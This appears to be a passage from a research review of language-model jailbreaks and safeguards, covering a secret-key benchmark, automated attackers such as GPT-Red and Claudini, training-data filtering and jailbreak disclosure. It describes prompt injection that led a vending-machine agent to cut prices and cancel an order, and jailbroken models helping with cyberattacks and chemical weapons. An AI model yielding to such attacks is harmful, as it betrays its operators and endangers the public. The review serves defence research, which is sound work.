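| Task | An assistant answers questions about a document. Its prompt also contains a random 20-digit key, new for each session, which it must keep secret. |
| Failure | The attacker learns the key. At the end of the session the attacker submits one guess, and a program checks it. |
| Attacker's budget | Up to 100 messages of 500 tokens each, with any wording. The attacker knows how the defence works and may practise on a copy for 40 hours. |
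| Score | The share of keys recovered in sessions of 1, 10 and 100 messages, together with the share of ordinary questions the assistant answers correctly. |

The attacker has to submit the 20-digit key because a model can leak it in disguise, for example backwards or in a code, and a program that searched the model's answers for the digits would miss it. A blind guess has a 1 in 10^20 chance of being right. Scoring answers to ordinary questions as well stops a developer from winning with an assistant that says nothing. If attackers recover no keys in 300 sessions, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate for attacks of the same kind is below about 1%.

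This is much harder to defend against than small pixel changes, because the attacker can write anything and hold a long conversation. But nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful, so two teams can compare their results.

Success at protecting a secret key may not carry over to preventing real misuse. In Wu and colleagues' tests, longer reasoning helped a model protect a secret but barely changed how often models refused harmful requests. A key is also a single string, while a model's knowledge of chemistry is spread through its weights and can be expressed in many different ways.

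For a more realistic test, researchers could train a model on invented facts about an imaginary substance and forbid it to reveal them. Attackers couldn't have learned those facts anywhere else, so quizzing them afterwards would show how much they had got from the model. Researchers would still have to check, across many models, whether those that do well on this artificial test are also harder to jailbreak in practice.

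### Attackers that learn

Any such test is only as good as its attackers, and skilled people are too slow and expensive to attack every new version of a model.

OpenAI trained a language model, *GPT-Red*, to attack other models. It learned by self-play against a varied group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded it for causing a genuine failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and rewarded the defenders for resisting while still completing their tasks. Each scenario specified which text the attacker controlled and what counted as success. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs.

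OpenAI then rebuilt the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' prompt-injection competition and compared GPT-Red with human attackers. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human attackers succeeded in 13%. In Nasr and colleagues' study, by contrast, human competitors beat automated search. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the time or number of attempts each side had, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

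GPT-Red also successfully attacked a system in everyday use, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks generated by GPT-Red. The model fails on 0.05% of what OpenAI calls direct prompt injections, and OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability. The test scenarios were new to the model, but the attacks still came from GPT-Red. KataGo also did well against the attackers it had trained against, but not against a separately trained one. GPT-Red's attacks are probably far more varied than those of KataGo's opponents, but only tests with an independent attacker can show how far the protection extends.

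Training against prompt injections doesn't necessarily prevent jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that withstood every attack in FAR.AI's July test, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that a universal jailbreak got it to help with cyberattacks.

AI agents can also improve the algorithms that search for attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Code a library of 33 published methods, their results and a fixed computing budget for each trial. The agent read the results, wrote a new method, tested it and used the outcome to plan the next one, with almost no human help.

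| Target | Best earlier method | Best method found by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight filter from OpenAI | 47.5% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign, with 70 billion parameters | 82% | 100% |

The Meta-SecAlign result is more surprising because the agent had never worked on that model or on prompt injection. It had developed the method by making three other models print random strings of tokens. Defence researchers therefore can't attribute such a result to an attack tailored to their system.

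*Claudini* proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any new defence, much as AutoAttack became for image classifiers. A defence that passes could still fail against a person with a new idea, because most of the agent's progress came from combining and tuning parts of existing methods. The agent did much worse when the researchers gave it only one older method and internet access. All these methods also need a model's gradients, so outsiders can use them directly only on open-weight models. In an earlier benchmark that the paper cites, the best agents broke 21% of real image defences, compared with 75% of those written as exercises.

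### Defences against unseen attacks

Stronger attackers help a defender only if the model also learns to resist attacks they didn't find. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that this may be easier than it seems, because most new jailbreaks combine skills from earlier ones. A skill might be claiming professional authority or asking for an answer in code.

They tested the idea in four steps:

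1. Software extracted the skills used in 32 attack papers published over two years.
2. It compressed them into a smaller dictionary, and language models described each entry in plain words.
3. The team checked how well a few dictionary entries could account for attacks left out of the dictionary.
4. They trained models on many different combinations of skills instead of on complete attacks from the papers.

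In dictionary learning, software represents an attack as a list of numbers a and looks for an approximation

a ≈ w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

where each s is a skill and each w says how much of it the attack uses. The dictionary is "sparse" if nearly all the weights are zero, so that a few skills are enough to describe any one attack.

If a dictionary has 50 skills and an attack uses three of them, there are 19,600 possible combinations. That is far more than anyone could collect from published attacks, but a developer can generate them from the 50 skills. Adding one new skill adds 1,225 combinations, while more examples of old skills add none. This fits Dabas and colleagues' finding that covering more skills matters and more data alone is not enough.

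Their training substantially improved robustness to unseen attacks, including jailbreaks spread over several messages, and kept over-refusal low. This result is stronger evidence than the dictionary's ability to describe new attacks, since a large enough dictionary could describe almost anything after the fact. The agent in *Claudini* also made most of its progress by recombining known methods, as FAR.AI did to find its jailbreaks.

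The approach offers less against an attack that uses a new skill. After KataGo's developers trained it on circular groups, an attacker found the two-stone "gift", which no combination of circular attacks would have produced. An attacker who knows what is in the dictionary can also look for skills outside it. A harmful task split into harmless questions may not need adversarial skill in any single message.

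### Limiting what a broken model can do

A developer who expects some attacks to succeed can try to limit the damage. CaMeL does this by restricting an agent's actions. The equivalent for a model that only answers questions is to ensure it lacks dangerous knowledge. Limits on a model's knowledge or abilities are common for language models and increasingly common for specialised biological tools, according to the *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic.

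O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested removing text about dual-use biology from the training data. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on relevant topics. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The stricter version dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. This classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

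O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version without the list of options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of unrelated abilities.

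The main test was whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. Earlier defences, applied after a model's initial training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that filtering had removed. Circuit breakers, one of these earlier defences, quickly stopped working even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia text, so someone adapting a model for an innocent purpose could remove them by accident. Training on the same text did not undo the filtering.

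In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They think good training data would be harder to get. The WMDP data and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and making truly dangerous material might require scarcer expertise.

An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Adding circuit breakers stopped this, and the two defences together worked better than either alone against several other attacks. But no model withstood an attacker who both trained it further and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the danger is smaller than it sounds, because a person who can find the right text could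 read it themselves. The danger grows if the model can combine or apply what it reads better than the attacker could.

Filtering training data seems to work for removing knowledge but not behaviour. Other teams that removed toxic text found their models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply from almost anything. If they are right, filtering would do little against prompt injection, because an agent doesn't need rare knowledge to follow an injected instruction such as forwarding someone's inbox.

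The models were also small, had not been trained as chat assistants and were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. A much more capable model might infer missing facts from the information it retains. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may help people use published papers and open-source software to restore abilities that developers had filtered out of biological tools.

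O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about biological threats. This was not convincingly better than filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores instead of lowering them.

### Standards that rise with capability

Companies have no agreed way to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Most standards for managing AI risks date from before general-purpose models and deal with narrow systems, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from a research organisation that studies AI governance, makes seven recommendations for one area of risk. Companies would:

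- test safeguards on shared benchmarks, and report results for each type of biological risk together with the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts
- report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do
- report separately on each major version of a service, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms
- specify how safeguards must get stronger as the model could give more help with biological misuse
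- explain how they reassess safeguards after new findings
- give vetted researchers access to more capable versions
- add other oversight wherever they relax a model's restrictions for those researchers.

Amer and colleagues' formula for expected loss shows why requirements should rise. If a new model would make each successful attack ten times as damaging, the success rate has to fall to a tenth of its old value to keep the expected loss the same. More people would probably attack the new model too, so the rate might have to fall further.

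The second recommendation matters because a success rate alone leaves out most of what a company needs to know. In Davies's comparison, the UK AI Security Institute eventually jailbroke both models, and only the time taken showed that the later one was harder to break. Schwinn and colleagues likewise treat the attacker's effort as part of the threat model. A useful report would give the hours, money and number of queries an attack needed, along with the attacker's skill and access to the model.

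Effort is harder to measure than success because it depends on who is attacking and what is already public. The DeepSeek jailbreak posted on social media may have taken days to invent, but the next person only had to copy it. Companies should report how much effort it takes to find a new jailbreak, how much it takes to reuse one, and how long a published jailbreak keeps working.

Parts of a common standard already exist. FAR.AI's leaderboard compares four companies' models by attack cost. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces a measure for biology, where methods for making vaccines can also help someone engineer a virus. For hacking, Anthropic has published a jailbreak severity scale, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

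GovAI presents its recommendations as a start, since they mainly cover the model and leave out much of the surrounding system, such as checks on who may use it and monitoring after release. It sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine results for the whole system and show which attackers that system can withstand. Nobody has yet shown that a higher level would mean less misuse, and setting the levels will be difficult while researchers disagree about how to measure robustness.

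### Reporting jailbreaks

A company can fix a jailbreak only if the company knows about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people who find one often have no safe way to report it. Barton-Cooper, who finds jailbreaks, e-mailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. Google's reporting tools let users mark an answer as unsafe but give them nowhere to describe the method that produced it.

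OpenAI and Anthropic pay approved researchers for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement bars them from discussing jailbreaks without permission, even after the jailbreaks are fixed. Such terms leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The companies also grade the reports themselves, using criteria that researchers can't see, and have an incentive to play down serious findings.

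Anthropic's newer programme for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking is much more open, though unpaid. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, warn other companies, and publish the finding once Anthropic has agreed on the timing. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government reportedly had access to Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure explains the difference better than the seriousness of the risk.

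They ask developers to take four steps now: limit confidentiality agreements to the dangerous details and a fixed period, publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year, and share jailbreak data with each other. Later, they want an independent clearinghouse that would receive each report, grade it, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. The clearinghouse would give companies time to fix the problem before the researcher published, and would publish statistics on how long repairs took.

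In computer security, the coordination centre CERT/CC has passed reports of software flaws to the companies concerned since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process. The tool depends on AI companies choosing to take part.

Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides could be right about different jailbreaks. Fear of lawsuits may be harder to overcome, because a company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew of the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would both benefit from better terms for people who find jailbreaks, and much of their evidence comes from their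 own experience, though anyone can check the published rules of the reward programmes. Even a perfect reporting system would help fix only the weaknesses that people find in models that companies still control.

Outsiders also need access before a model's release. SecureBio asks developers for a version as close as possible to the one they will release. It also asks for a version without filters or safety training, to see what the model could do if its safeguards failed. It has published its own reports on such tests, including one on GPT-5.5. By contrast, when Anthropic released Fable, concerns about its safeguards reached the people involved through informal channels, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*.

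Independent work also needs money. The blog post *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* describes AI Forge, a new US government programme that will fund one-year university projects on adversarial robustness and two related subjects, with $750,000 to $3 million or more per project. This could pay for a good deal of testing, but probably not for training an attacker on the scale of GPT-Red.

### Where the requirements conflict

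A company that explains how its filters work helps attackers, but one that keeps them secret prevents other researchers from checking its claims. Rando and colleagues worry more about secrecy, and cite cases in computer security where keeping researchers from examining a system led to serious breaches. Frequent updates protect users but also make research harder, because they leave researchers with nothing stable to test. A company could keep the old version available to vetted researchers while everyone else uses the repaired one. The special access that Schwinn and colleagues propose could work this way, provided its terms let researchers publish what they find.

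Developers of automated attackers face a similar choice about whether to release them. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, which keeps it away from criminals but also prevents other companies from testing against it. *Claudini* released its attacks and code, so any developer can use them to test a defence, but anyone else can use them to attack an open-weight model that its developer can no longer repair.

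Rising standards make it harder to compare models over time. If testers use a stronger attacker every year, a new model may score worse than its predecessor even though it is more robust, but if they keep the same attacker, developers will learn to beat it. Testers could use the old attacker to compare models and a new one to get a realistic estimate of robustness, but this takes more work, and they would have to keep the new attacker away from developers.

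Removing dangerous knowledge from a model may also make dangerous requests harder to recognise. A model trained without text about a pathogen could miss a disguised question about it, and so could a filter trained on the same data. A company could protect the model with a filter trained on more of this material, but that filter would then contain some of the knowledge the company had removed. The company would have to keep the filter on its own computers, where it couldn't protect copies of an open-weight model that other people run.
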